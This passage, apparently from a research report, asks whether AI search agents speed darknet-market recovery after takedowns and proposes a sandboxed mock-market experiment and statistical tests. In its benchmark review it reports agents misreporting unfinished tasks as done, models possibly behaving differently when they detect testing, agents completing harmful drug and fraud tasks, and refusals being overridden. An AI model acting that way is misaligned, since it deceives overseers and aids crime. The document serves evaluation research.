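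Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. The calculation uses general benchmark scores, so the gap could be larger or smaller for work on darknet markets. Judging by BrowseComp scores, the gap already seems very small for finding public information.

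If the three-month gap holds, a restriction that applies only to closed models would keep a new ability from vendors for about three months. That delay could help if police planned a takedown for those months. The restriction would do little to stop vendors from using AI to read forum posts, because open-weight models can already do that.

Many people will still use closed models because they are easier to use. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, although much smaller ones also do well at search. People can rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, but that company could monitor and ban them as a developer would. An agent also needs access to a search service, whose operator can set its own rules. These measures would not stop a determined vendor with a suitable computer, but they could discourage occasional buyers, who are the most likely to give up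 after a closure.

Open-weight models also help the police. An agency can run one on its own computers without sending evidence to a private company, and can keep using the same version throughout a long case.

### Who gains more from the same tools

AI search agents probably help vendors and buyers more than investigators in the first days after a takedown, because displaced users can ask for news as soon as their market closes. Over several years, investigators probably gain more than vendors, because they will have a seized database to search and new accounts to compare with it.

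AI agents could save police a lot of work in identifying vendors. In one test, Lermen and colleagues paid $1–4 per profile for an agent to search the web for a person's identity, which could take a human investigator hours. At $4 each, checking all 3,200 Archetyp vendors would cost $12,800. If an investigator needed five hours per vendor, the same job would take 16,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. The agent would miss many vendors and misidentify some, but police could check far more accounts than they can now.

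That does not mean they could make arrests nine years sooner, because the formula for faster search applies to police as well. If linking accounts takes two weeks of a year-long case, instant linking would shorten the case by only 4 percent. Officers would still have to gather evidence that a court will accept, and often work with police abroad. The main benefit would be helping police choose better cases, for instance by revealing that several small accounts belong to one large vendor.

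Investigators can also keep old posts and search them again whenever models improve, while a vendor has to avoid mistakes on every account. A vendor who started over undetected in 2025 might still be identified with a model released in 2028.

However, Manolache and colleagues warn that authorship analysis could also expose undercover officers, as well as whistleblowers and dissidents who depend on anonymity. If officers became easier to recognise, police would find it harder to repeat an operation like Hansa.

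Court records from TorNado and earlier operations could provide a better test of this balance, because some of them will establish which accounts a convicted vendor ran. Researchers could give a language model only the text that was public before the arrest, then count how many of those accounts it linked and how many unrelated ones it included by mistake. They could also measure how long after the vendor moved the model could make its first correct link. If that took months, the tool might help police make arrests but would do little to slow the recovery already under way.

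## How could a controlled test measure an agent's effect on recovery?

Researchers could build an isolated set of mock marketplaces with no real goods or sellers, shut one down, and time how long people take to resume trading with and without an AI search agent. Nobody appears to have done this. Existing tests of harmful agent use mostly record whether a model refuses or completes a single task, so researchers can't convert the scores into recovery time.

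### What existing tests measure

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the best-known of these tests, contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including drugs and fraud. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, such as a search engine or an email program, that return prepared text. The agent earns points for each correct step on a written checklist, and a second model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic. Every task also has a harmless version on the same subject, which helps to distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that can't do it.

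In one AgentHarm task, the user asks for a fake passport from someone on the dark web. The simulated search engine returns the same two invented sites for any query containing the word "passport", so the agent has very little to search or compare. Its score doesn't depend on how long it takes.

AgentHarm scores in 2024 varied widely, even when researchers made the harmful requests directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85 percent of requests and scored 13.5 percent, while Mistral Large 2 refused 1 percent and scored 82 percent. The most recent published result appears to be in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which reports a violation rate of 30 percent on AgentHarm and almost zero for harmful requests in ordinary chat. The two sets of requests differ, so the gap may not be entirely due to the model working as an agent rather than answering in chat.

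In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) replaced the imitation tools with working websites: a forum, a shop, a code-sharing site and a system for managing a shop. They wrote 250 harmful tasks, each with a harmless twin, and added illegal drugs to the shop's stock. One task asks for the price range of the psychedelics on sale, which is a little like what a displaced buyer might ask. But the agent starts on the shop's home page and the shop stays open, so the task doesn't test whether the agent can find a new shop after a takedown.

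The main safety score measures how often an agent that completed a harmless task also completed its harmful twin. GPT-4o did so about 68 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45 percent. The score fairly compares the willingness of strong and weak agents, but it does not account for time.

Newer tests use longer tasks. *SafePro* (2026), which covers professional work, has instructions that are on average more than eight times as long as AgentHarm's. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tracks 13 models through whole runs and counts failures that occur after a model initially refuses. Both still score a single agent on a single assignment.

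*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed five agents on 50 harmful tasks on a real phone with commercial apps. The agents completed 68.8 percent of the tasks on average. The researchers did the same tasks by hand in an average of 78 seconds. A small open-weight agent, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, took 58 seconds per task, but the commercial models took between 204 and 320 seconds. These times cover tasks such as posting a comment or sending a message, where the user already knows what to do, so they don't show how long someone would need to work out which of several markets is genuine.

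*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test to that problem. It rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then gave agents ordinary errands on these sites, such as booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment. The six models were deceived by between 11 and 35 percent of the scams. Most of the models were fast, cheaper versions such as Claude Haiku 5.5, so the strongest models may be deceived less often.

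Two of Wu and colleagues' findings matter for displaced users. In 45 percent of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. The researchers also told two models that they could consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs. However, every run begins with the agent already on the site, so the test leaves out the search. It also has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse than the agents.

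### Building the test market

The test market could have seven sites: one that closes, three genuine competitors, two fake copies of the closed site, and one secretly run by the "police". It would also need a forum, a news page and an ordinary search engine that covers all of them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market, might provide a base, since it already supports searching, matching, negotiating and paying. Researchers could add the closure and the fake sites.

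The goods could be numbered tokens whose quality buyers learn only after paying. Sellers would earn real money from sales and buyers from the quality of what they bought, so both would have a reason to care about ratings. The experiment would then run in five steps:

1. Participants trade for several sessions, during which sellers collect ratings and regular customers.
2. The researchers close the largest site without warning. Participants lose whatever they had in escrow, and the forum fills with conflicting explanations.
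3. The fake copies appear, and the police-run site carries on as normal.
4. Participants try to resume trading before a deadline.
5. Partway through, the "police" reveal the site they have been running, and its users have to move again.

Each fake copy should contain at least one sign that it is fake, because otherwise the test would measure luck. Wu and colleagues followed the same rule with their scam sites. The sign should not be too obvious. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, uses hazards that are visible only to someone who combines two harmless-looking facts. Similarly, a fake copy could give an opening date that contradicts a forum post elsewhere.

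The police-run site should have no warning sign, since Hansa's users noticed nothing. Agents could not avoid the site by reading more carefully, so a difference between groups would come from how soon people moved and how many chose the same site.

| Measure | What the market's server would record |
|---|---|
| Time to a correct move | Time from the closure until a seller has proved their identity and listed goods on a genuine site, or a buyer has ordered there |
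| Share who land on a fake site | Participants who enter a password or send a payment on a fake copy |
| Share who land on the police-run site | Participants who register before the "police" reveal themselves |
| Share of buyers reconnected | Buyers who, by the deadline, have ordered from a seller they used before the closure |

A participant who lands on a fake site first can still make a correct move later, but timing continues until they do, so the main measure includes the time lost to mistakes. A move to the police-run site does not count as correct. However, the researchers should also track total sales across all the working sites, including the police-run one, because trade there looks like recovery until the site closes.

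Researchers should score these outcomes from the server's records, since other scoring methods can disagree. Tur and colleagues report two completion rates for GPT-4o on harmful tasks, 34.7 and 22.8 percent. The higher figure seems to come from a model that graded the runs and the lower one from automatic checks of the websites. In *SafePro*, one model judged the agent GPT-5-mini unsafe in 55.6 percent of cases and another in 63.8 percent. An agent's own account is also unreliable. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, found that in 75 percent of failures, the agent reported the job finished although it had never made a required change.

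### Three groups to compare

The researchers would randomly assign people to use either ordinary search or an AI search agent, and would also run the agent on its own. The difference in results between the two groups is the uplift. Comparing the agent's results on its own with those of the people using it would show whether people help or hinder it.

That third group is worth including because people do not always use a model as well as they could. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models and also tested the models alone. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them. If the same happened in the test market, the uplift measured today would understate what users could gain by learning to leave more of the work to the agent.

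The agent might also do worse alone than with a person's help. Yin and colleagues made familiar website tasks harder by changing the websites, and the agents' pass rates fell by 22.9 percentage points. People's pass rates fell by 10 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task. A takedown is a similarly abrupt change, so a person might catch a problem that the agent misses. Because people did better on their second attempt, there is also reason to let each person take part only once, or at least to count only the first closure they experience.

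Randomised trials of uplift in laboratory biology offer lessons in method. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) assigned 153 beginners to work with or without language models for eight weeks. The researchers registered their main outcome and analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever result looked best. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. Participants inevitably knew, as they would in the test market, but recording moves automatically on a server would keep assessors' expectations from biasing the data.

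A test would also need to keep the comparison group from using AI, including the AI-written summaries that many search engines now put above their results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked these summaries for participants assigned to work without AI. They also gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. Without similar training, a test of search agents would partly measure how quickly people learn to use an unfamiliar program.

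Instructions could also distort the comparison. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence warning that some websites might be scams, deception fell by 24 percentage points across three models. Most displaced users already know that fake markets exist, so both groups should get the same warning. The researchers could then record how many participants pass it on to their agent.

Zhang and colleagues had participants write down their best answer so far, and their confidence in it, at regular intervals. Doing the same in the test market would help show which part of the move an agent speeds up. Someone with an agent might pick the right site after ten minutes and then spend an hour deciding whether to trust it. With a note every ten minutes, researchers could separate these two stages, which they couldn't do from the time to a correct move alone.

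### Separating ability from willingness

An agent might fail to speed up a move because it can't help or because it refuses. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, illustrates the difference with a simple formula:

expected harm = (1 − refusal rate) × average severity when the model answers

GPT-3.5 never refused, and its answers had an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no answer to 10.5 percent of requests, but its answers to the rest had a higher average severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. A developer who saw only the expected harm would not know whether to work on refusals or on making the model's answers less harmful.

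The test market should therefore come in two versions with the same pages, fake copies and deadlines. In the lawful version, participants sell craft supplies and need to find a new marketplace because their legal one has suddenly shut down. Agents have no good reason to refuse this task, so it measures ability. The illicit version measures refusal, because its pages and requests make clear that the goods are illegal drugs and that police closed the site. The goods are imaginary in both versions.

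The illicit version needs no human participants, because refusal depends on the model. The researchers could give an agent four requests, each involving it more deeply than the last: to summarise news of the closure, to compare the remaining sites, to open an account, and to list or order goods. They should make each request plainly, without trying to get around the model's safeguards. An agent might reasonably answer the first request and decline the last, and a single refusal rate would hide that difference.

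The researchers should count refusals over the whole run. When Sun and colleagues checked only the first step, GPT-5.4 refused 37.9 percent of 1,381 tasks. It refused 76 percent of the 50 tasks from this set that they ran in full on a phone. They also found that a model can recognise harm without refusing to cause it. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B correctly identified 68.8 percent of harmful instructions when asked to judge them, but refused none when asked to carry them out.

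A test should count empty answers separately from explicit refusals, because a blank answer might come from a safety filter or from a technical fault, and a user could get past a fault by trying again. In *FUSE*, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no usable answer to 23 percent of requests. It explicitly refused 3.5 percent, and its answers to the other 19.5 percent were blank or invalid.

Suppose an agent saves people 40 minutes in the lawful version and refuses 75 percent of the time in the illicit one. Multiplying 40 minutes by the 25 percent of requests it doesn't refuse suggests an average saving of ten minutes. That estimate would be too low if people who are refused switch to another agent, and some open-weight agents in Sun and colleagues' study never refused. For determined users, the ability of the best agent that will help them matters more than the average refusal rate.

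The calculation also assumes that a model that agrees to help works as well on the illicit task as on the lawful one. Some evidence supports this. After Andriushchenko and colleagues overrode Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals, the model scored about 82 percent both on the harmful tasks it attempted and on the harmless versions. That model dates from 2024, so the researchers would need to check whether the same is true of newer ones.

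### How many participants the test needs

The test would need about 66 completed moves across two equally sized groups to detect a doubling of the completion rate. This rate is the chance that someone who has not yet moved will do so in the next minute. If that chance stays constant over time, doubling it halves the median completion time, for example from 60 minutes to 30.

The standard formula comes from medical trials that compare how long patients survive. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* attributes it to a 1983 paper by Schoenfeld. For two equal groups, the number of completed moves required is:

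*d* = 4 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln *HR*)²

*HR*, the hazard ratio, is the completion rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, so here it is 2. The value *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent significance level, which means the test would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time if agents made none. The value *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which means the test would detect a true doubling 80 percent of the time. The result is 4 × 2.80² / 0.693², or 65.3, which rounds up to 66.

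*Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains where the formula comes from. With *d* completed moves in two equal groups, the estimated logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 2/√*d*. To meet both targets, the true logarithm must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the standard error can be at most about 0.25, which requires *d* to be at least 66.

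The formula gives the number of completed moves the test needs. To get the number of participants, researchers divide that number by the average chance of finishing, as *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* does for heart disease trials. If half the people with ordinary search finish before the deadline, doubling the rate means that 75 percent of those with agents will. The average is 62.5 percent, so the test needs 106 people. The table repeats the calculation for smaller effects, still assuming that half of the ordinary search group finishes.

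| Completion rate with an agent | Completed moves needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 66 | 106 |
| 1.5 times as high | 191 | 334 |
| 1.25 times as high | 631 | About 1,170 |

A doubling in speed may be too much to expect. Suppose a move takes 60 minutes, half of it spent reading, and an agent halves the reading time. The move now takes 45 minutes, so people complete it about 1.33 times as fast. Detecting a speedup of that size would take about 380 completed moves.

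Low completion rates could also make an effect hard to detect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people without language models and 40.4 percent of those with them would finish the main series of tasks. Only 6.6 and 5.2 percent did, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If only 10 percent of the ordinary search group finished a move in the test market, detecting a doubling would take about 456 people instead of 106. A pilot would help the researchers set a realistic deadline.

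Researchers could also collect more data from each participant by recording when people finish each step. In one of the laboratory tasks, the advantage of people with language models was clearer in their timing than in their final success rate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also found differences in the early steps of tasks that few people completed.

Sixty-six moves would not be enough for every measure. Buyers and sellers have different tasks, so the test would need 66 moves by buyers and another 66 by sellers. Measuring mistakes would take even more people, with about 290 in each group needed to detect a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share who land on a fake site. With 53 in each group, the test could reliably detect only a much larger rise, such as from 20 to 45 percent.

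The formula also assumes that an agent raises the completion rate by the same factor throughout. An agent might instead help a lot in the first ten minutes and not at all afterwards, so the researchers could also compare the average time each group took to move, counting people who never moved as taking until the deadline.

### From individual moves to a whole network

Recovery is harder to study than individual moves because people who trade with each other affect each other's results. If someone with an agent posts a good answer on the forum, people without agents can read it and move sooner. That would narrow the difference between the two groups, and the test would understate the agent's effect.

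Researchers could start by giving each participant a private copy of the market in which software plays everyone else. They could then estimate how long a participant takes to make a correct move without interference from other participants, but not whether human buyers and sellers find each other again. To test that, they would need several shared markets, with agents available to everyone in some and to nobody in the others.

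A test in which participants share markets needs more people, because those in the same market tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of people per market and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 20 people per market and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the required sample from 106 to about 207. Those participants would fill only ten or 11 markets, so one unusual market could strongly affect the result.

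A simulation could carry the results to a population too large for any experiment. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) sets out a general framework in which many simulated users and agents interact over successive steps. It judges an agent by whether it attracts and keeps users over time, not by how well it answers one question. For recovery, researchers could adapt this approach as follows:

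1. They create thousands of simulated buyers and sellers, with a few large sellers making about half the sales, as on real markets.
2. They close one market. Each simulated person takes as long to search as someone in the experiment's ordinary search group.
3. They adjust what the experiment could not measure, such as how long sellers wait to see who is arrested, until the simulation matches published data. For instance, about two thirds of the users who move should go to the same market in the first week.
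4. They check the simulation against a closure they did not use in step 3.
5. They change only the search times and mistakes, replacing them with those of the group with agents, and measure how much sooner sales recover.

An agent's effect on the network can be larger or smaller than its effect on individual buyers and sellers. Suppose that three days after a closure, 60 percent of buyers and 30 percent of sellers have moved to the same new market. If they move independently, 18 percent of the old buyer-seller pairs can trade again. If agents raise the two shares to 80 and 50 percent, the figure more than doubles to 40 percent. But if the agents give different advice, and the people using them split evenly and independently between two markets, only half of those pairs end up in the same market. The figure is then 20 percent, and most of the gain is lost.

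Several combinations of assumptions might fit the published data equally well. A simulation with fearful sellers who search quickly could produce the same recovery time as one with calm sellers who search slowly, but agents would save far more time in the second. The researchers should therefore report the range of results from every combination that fits. The available data also come mainly from 2013 to 2021, so a good fit would not prove that the simulation describes a market that closes today.

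The useful result from the experiment is the number of minutes or hours saved at each step. The percentage of time saved should not go straight into a forecast, because a test that lasts an afternoon has to compress the months sellers spend earning ratings but can't compress reading in the same way. Search therefore takes up a much larger share of the test than of a real recovery.

### Whether people would behave realistically

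A displaced vendor may lose a reputation worth thousands of dollars and could go to prison, while a test participant might lose a $20 bonus. People with little to lose probably spend less time checking a site before they join, so the test would underestimate how long a real move takes and might overestimate how many people end up on fake sites.

Letting participants earn their ratings before the closure would help, because people tend to care more about ratings they have worked for. The researchers could also randomly assign bonuses of $5, $20 or $80 to vary the stakes. If an agent saves the same amount of time at every level, the result is more likely to hold at higher stakes. If the saving shrinks as the bonus grows, a real vendor would probably save less time than any group in the test.

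A financial penalty cannot reproduce the fear of arrest. The "police" in the experiment could take a participant's earnings, but that is closer to losing money in an exit scam than to facing a criminal charge. The experiment is therefore better for measuring how long people take to search and check than for predicting how many would give up or start again under a new name.

Test participants who are students and have never sold anything online resemble newcomers to a darknet market. People who already run shops on ordinary marketplaces would be a better substitute for established vendors, since they know how ratings work and how to write a listing. Including both groups would test whether newcomers gain more from agents, as seems likely.

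### Whether models would notice the test

A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often to look safe, or less often because it believes the scenario isn't real. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9 percent of its safety audits, and acknowledges that the model might sometimes have noticed without mentioning it.

Agents detecting the test is mainly a problem for the illicit version, since detection would probably not change how a model helps someone move a craft shop. The researchers could run the illicit version with more and less realistic pages and compare the refusal rates. If the rates differ a lot, they should not treat either as the rate in real use. They could also search the agents' written reasoning for mentions of a test, but an agent may detect the test without mentioning it.

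Once the test pages are public, developers may also include them in training data, and a model could then memorize which site is fake. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept 30 percent of their tasks private for this reason. Researchers running the test market could likewise keep a set of sites private and change which sites are fake in each run.

### Conducting and publishing the test safely

The test market should have no connection to the internet and contain no names, addresses, logos or text copied from real darknet markets. All payments and personal details should be fictitious. The agent then cannot reach a real market or send anyone money, even if it makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues took similar precautions by hosting almost everything on their own computers and simulating the final payments.

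Sun and colleagues needed a stricter rule because they used real apps. A person approved every action before the phone carried it out, and blocked the final harmful one, such as sending an abusive comment. A closed market makes this approval unnecessary, which improves the timing because a human reviewer would slow the agent down.

To protect human participants, an ethics board should review the plan, particularly the secret police-run site, which involves deceiving them. Participants could agree beforehand that some sites may not be what they seem, and the researchers could explain everything afterwards. Nobody should lose their own money, and the lawful version of the test avoids asking anyone to act as a drug dealer.

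Detailed results could show vendors which agent finds a new market fastest and show scammers which fake pages fooled the most agents. The overall result would be much less useful to them. If agents save an average of 30 minutes, that figure could help a police force or a developer decide how much to worry, but it would not help anyone join a market.

The researchers could publish the design, the analysis, average times with margins of error, and each group's error rate. They could withhold the agents' exact instructions, as Lermen and colleagues did, along with complete records of successful runs and the details that made a fake site convincing. Developers could see their own models' results before publication to give them time to fix problems.

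Withholding these details would prevent other researchers from fully repeating the test. One solution is to let them apply for access to the test market without making it public. Someone other than the researchers should help decide what to release, since researchers benefit from publishing. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' trial, an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication, although two of the trial's funders had seats on it. A board for the test market could include a criminologist, a police investigator and someone who works with people who use drugs, and it should set the rules for release before anyone knows the results.

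## Could the effect be detected in data from real takedowns?

Researchers almost certainly could not detect the effect by comparing recovery times from before and after AI search agents appeared, because large markets close too rarely and recovery times vary too much. If they vary as much as the largest study suggests, researchers would need about 72 closures before agents appeared and 72 after to show that agents had halved recovery times. They would have a better chance if they followed individual vendors after one large closure.

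### How an interrupted time series works

An interrupted time series uses a regression to predict what would have happened without an event, then compares the prediction with what did happen. For weekly sales, a simple version is:

log(sales) = *a* + *b* × week + season + *c* × after + *d* × weeks since the closure

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the usual growth. "After" is 0 until the closure and 1 from then on, so *c* measures the sudden drop. *d* measures any extra growth that brings sales back to their old trend. If sales halve (*c* = −0.69) and then grow by an extra 5 percent a week (*d* = 0.05), they reach the trend again after 0.69/0.05, or about 14 weeks. If *d* were 0.10, they would take about seven weeks.

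If recovery had become faster, *d* would therefore be larger after recent closures than after older ones. But each closure gives only one estimate of *d*, and growth is harder to measure than a sudden drop. Van Buskirk and colleagues found clear drops in vendor numbers after the 2014 and 2015 closures but no significant change in growth.

With better data, the method has measured the effect of takedowns on a different illegal service. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied websites that charge a fee to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. Police seized 49 of these services' web addresses in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. In one of four datasets, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the first seizures. The study's regression, which adjusts for trend and season, implies a drop of 39 percent, with an uncertainty range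 of 3 to 62 percent. Attacks dropped in all four datasets, for six weeks at most.

Even this result is uncertain, because attacks often decrease around Christmas. In the same dataset, they dropped by about 37 percent around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, though two of the other datasets show no significant drop then. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on what the police achieved.

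Between the two waves, the median time from registering a new web address to getting the site back online fell from eight hours to two. Vu and colleagues presume that the operators were better prepared the second time, but someone could easily have credited AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks before the first wave. The median time from seizure to return rose from 19 hours to 42, so the sites came back later even though the step after registration was faster.

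The two groups of services also differed. Of the 48 services seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, while nine of the 11 seized in the second had already survived the first. The researchers had too few cases to test whether the differences in return time were due to chance.

### What it would take to attribute a change to AI

A before-and-after comparison is simpler than an interrupted time series. Researchers measure recovery time the same way for every closure, then compare the average from before agents were available with the average from afterward. Both methods show only whether recovery became faster. To attribute the change to AI, researchers would also have to know when traders began using agents and how quickly the traders would have recovered without them.

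There is no clear date when people began using AI agents to find illicit markets. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched fraud discussions on the forum Dread for AI terms and found them in 0.40 percent of posts and 0.27 percent of comments. About 92.5 percent of the matches came after ChatGPT's release, a period covering 38 percent of the timeline, so matches were about 20 times as frequent per month as before. This sharp change in what people discussed does not show when anyone first used an agent to find a market.

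A comparison group would help to rule out other causes. *Shedding Light on the Dark* compared Silk Road 2.0, where police had arrested a major drug dealer, with Agora and Evolution, where they had not. Sales and vendor numbers fell on Silk Road 2.0 relative to the other two. This difference-in-differences design works only if the event does not affect the comparison markets, which may not hold because vendors often sell on several markets at once. According to TRM Labs' *Deposits to Western DNMs fall by a third*, the seizure of the fairly obscure Monopoly Market had effects far beyond its own trade.

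Finding a comparison group for AI is even harder, because a new agent becomes available to users of every market at the same time. Researchers could compare countries where a company released its agent earlier with those where it released it later, but open-weight models would blur the difference.

### Why 72 closures before and 72 after

The calculation starts with the nine-day average and three-day median from ElBahrawy and colleagues. An average three times the median means that a few recoveries took much longer than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a common way to describe such data. If σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms, then:

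mean/median = e^(σ²/2)

Since 9/3 = 3, σ² is 2 × ln 3, or 2.197, and σ is 1.48. About two thirds of recovery times would then fall between 0.7 and 13 days. To compare two equal groups, the number of closures needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × σ² / (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the old typical recovery time divided by the new one, so it is 2 if agents halve the time. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, *z*₁ + *z*₂ is 2.80. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 2.197 / 0.480, or 71.7, which rounds up to 72.

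The largest study had 24 closures in eight years of data. At that rate, observing 72 more would take 24 years. Only nine of the 24 were police raids, so a study limited to takedowns would need 64 years to observe 72. Many closures also came close together. If closures within 30 days of one another count as one event, the dates in the preprint by ElBahrawy and colleagues give only 13 events.

Waiting for more closures would not make the effect detectable, because the "before" group is too small. To detect a halving, the standard error of the difference must be no more than 0.693/2.80, or 0.25. With 24 closures, the "before" average alone has a standard error of 1.48/√24, or 0.30, which later closures cannot reduce.

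DarkOwl's *The State of Darknet Marketplaces in 2025* (2025) lists four prominent markets that disappeared in mid-2025. Comparing the 24 older closures with those four could reliably detect only a change of at least ninefold in recovery time.

The figure of 72 depends on the ratio of the average to the median, so it would be the same if both were ten times too low. But the nine-day figure probably measures when trade stopped falling, not when it returned to its old level, so its spread may be wrong too. If 95 percent of recoveries from large takedowns took between one and six months, σ would be ln 6/3.92, or 0.46, and seven closures in each group would be enough to detect a halving of recovery time.

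Recovery time is unlikely to halve, though. In the earlier example of a 60-day recovery, agents that searched ten times faster shortened recovery by only 3 percent, or by 11 percent if they also halved the time spent checking. The table gives the number of closures needed in each group to detect these changes.

| Spread of recovery times (σ) | Time halved | 11 percent shorter | 3 percent shorter |
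|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 7 | About 230 | About 3,500 |
| 1.00 | 33 | About 1,100 | About 17,000 |
| 1.48 | 72 | About 2,400 | About 37,000 |

A better measure of recovery would therefore let researchers detect a large effect, but not the small one that seems more likely. Even seven closures may be hard to find, because the detailed evidence on large takedowns before AI search agents comes mainly from Silk Road, Operation Onymous, and AlphaBay and Hansa.

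### Other reasons for a faster recovery

If recovery has become faster since 2023, AI is not the most obvious explanation. The Global Initiative describes a quick response to the Archetyp takedown and attributes it to forums, signed identity proofs and encrypted messaging, without mentioning AI.

| Other explanation | Why recovery might be faster, or look faster | How to separate it from AI |
|---|---|---|
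| Better forums | Users find news and warnings in one place | Check whether recovery was already getting faster before agents; compare closures when the main forum was offline |
| Signed identity proofs | Vendors win back old customers sooner | After one closure, compare AI users and non-users among vendors who all posted proofs |
| Monero | Vendors who are harder to trace may return sooner; Bitcoin data also miss their sales | Use listings and reviews instead of payments; compare markets that take the same currencies |
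| Telegram and small shops | Vendors keep selling without joining another market | Follow vendors across all these channels, and analyse those with no other outlet separately |

Monero and the move away from markets also make the data harder to interpret. TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025* reports that 48 percent of the darknet markets launched that year accepted only Monero. If one of them closed and its users moved to a market that took Bitcoin, sales in the Bitcoin data would rise after the closure. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* describes police pressure pushing users towards vendors' own shops and Telegram. A researcher who watched only markets would count those users as lost, even if they bought elsewhere the next day.

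Other changes could hide a speed-up caused by AI. For example, the Operation TorNado arrests that Zorz describes may have slowed recovery while AI was speeding it up.

Estimates of recent sales also tend to be too low at first, because tracing companies continue to identify criminals' addresses for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM Labs raised its estimate of 2023's illicit cryptocurrency activity from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing estimates made the same length of time after each closure.

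Researchers sometimes cannot even tell whether a closure was a takedown, because police do not always announce one. CyberInsider's *Largest Western darknet market Abacus vanishes in suspected exit scam* notes that arrests linked to Monopoly came only months after the market disappeared, so a researcher working in the first few weeks might have classed the disappearance as an exit scam.

### Following vendors instead of markets

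One closure gives a single recovery time, but it can give thousands of relisting times (the time each vendor took to offer goods on another market). Researchers could compare the relisting times of vendors who use AI and vendors who do not after the same closure. Both groups would have access to the same forums and news and face the same police operation, so most other possible causes of faster relisting would affect both.

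Suppose 10 percent of vendors use AI and relist at 1.25 times the rate of the others. With *p* as the share who use AI and *HR* as the ratio of the two rates, the number of relistings needed is:

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (*p* × (1 − *p*) × (ln *HR*)²)

This gives 7.84 / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.0498), or about 1,750. Archetyp had about 3,200 vendors, so one takedown of that size could be enough if more than half of them reappeared under names researchers could recognise. That condition would be hard to meet without Grams, the search engine that van Wegberg and Verburgh used. Vendors who changed their identities would still be missing from the data.

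Researchers would also have to work out which vendors use AI to search. They could look for AI-written listings from before the closure, but a vendor might use AI to write advertisements and not to search. If only half of the vendors in the "AI" group used agents, the apparent ratio would fall from 1.25 to about 1.12. The study would then need about 6,300 relistings, nearly twice the number of vendors Archetyp had.

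Vendors who use AI may also be better organised than other vendors. Balakrishnan and Grinberg (2025) found in *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* that each additional product category raised the odds of being a large vendor by 169 percent. Researchers should therefore compare vendors with similar sales and product ranges. Better still, they could follow the same vendors through two closures and test whether recovery sped up more for those who adopted AI in between than for those who did not.

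### Records of people searching

AI developers could check more directly whether displaced users turn to agents by counting daily requests about a closed market and publishing the totals without anyone's conversations. A rise after a takedown would be weak evidence that vendors were using agents, because some of the added requests would come from journalists and researchers. If requests hardly rose, that would be better evidence that agents on the developers' own servers were not speeding up the recovery, though the counts would miss open-weight models run elsewhere.

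Police can also record visits to the notice that replaces a seized site. Vu and colleagues hosted such a page and logged 20.7 million requests. About a quarter of the IP addresses they recorded had visited more than one seized site, which showed people trying alternatives. This worked because the sites were on the ordinary web and few visitors hid their addresses. Tor hides visitors' addresses, so the same analysis wouldn't work for a darknet market, but police could still count visits from agents that identify themselves.

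### Which data researchers can still get

Much of the freely available data predates AI search agents. Balakrishnan and Grinberg's 2025 study used a cleaned copy of Agora's listings from 2014 and 2015. The cleaning removed duplicates and averaged the prices of repeated listings, so the copy is a poor record of when vendors listed or relisted their goods.

Researchers can find recent forum posts in CrimeBB, a collection held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Hughes and colleagues used it to study AI and cybercrime. The posts could help show when news and advice spread after a closure, but the collection doesn't include sales records.

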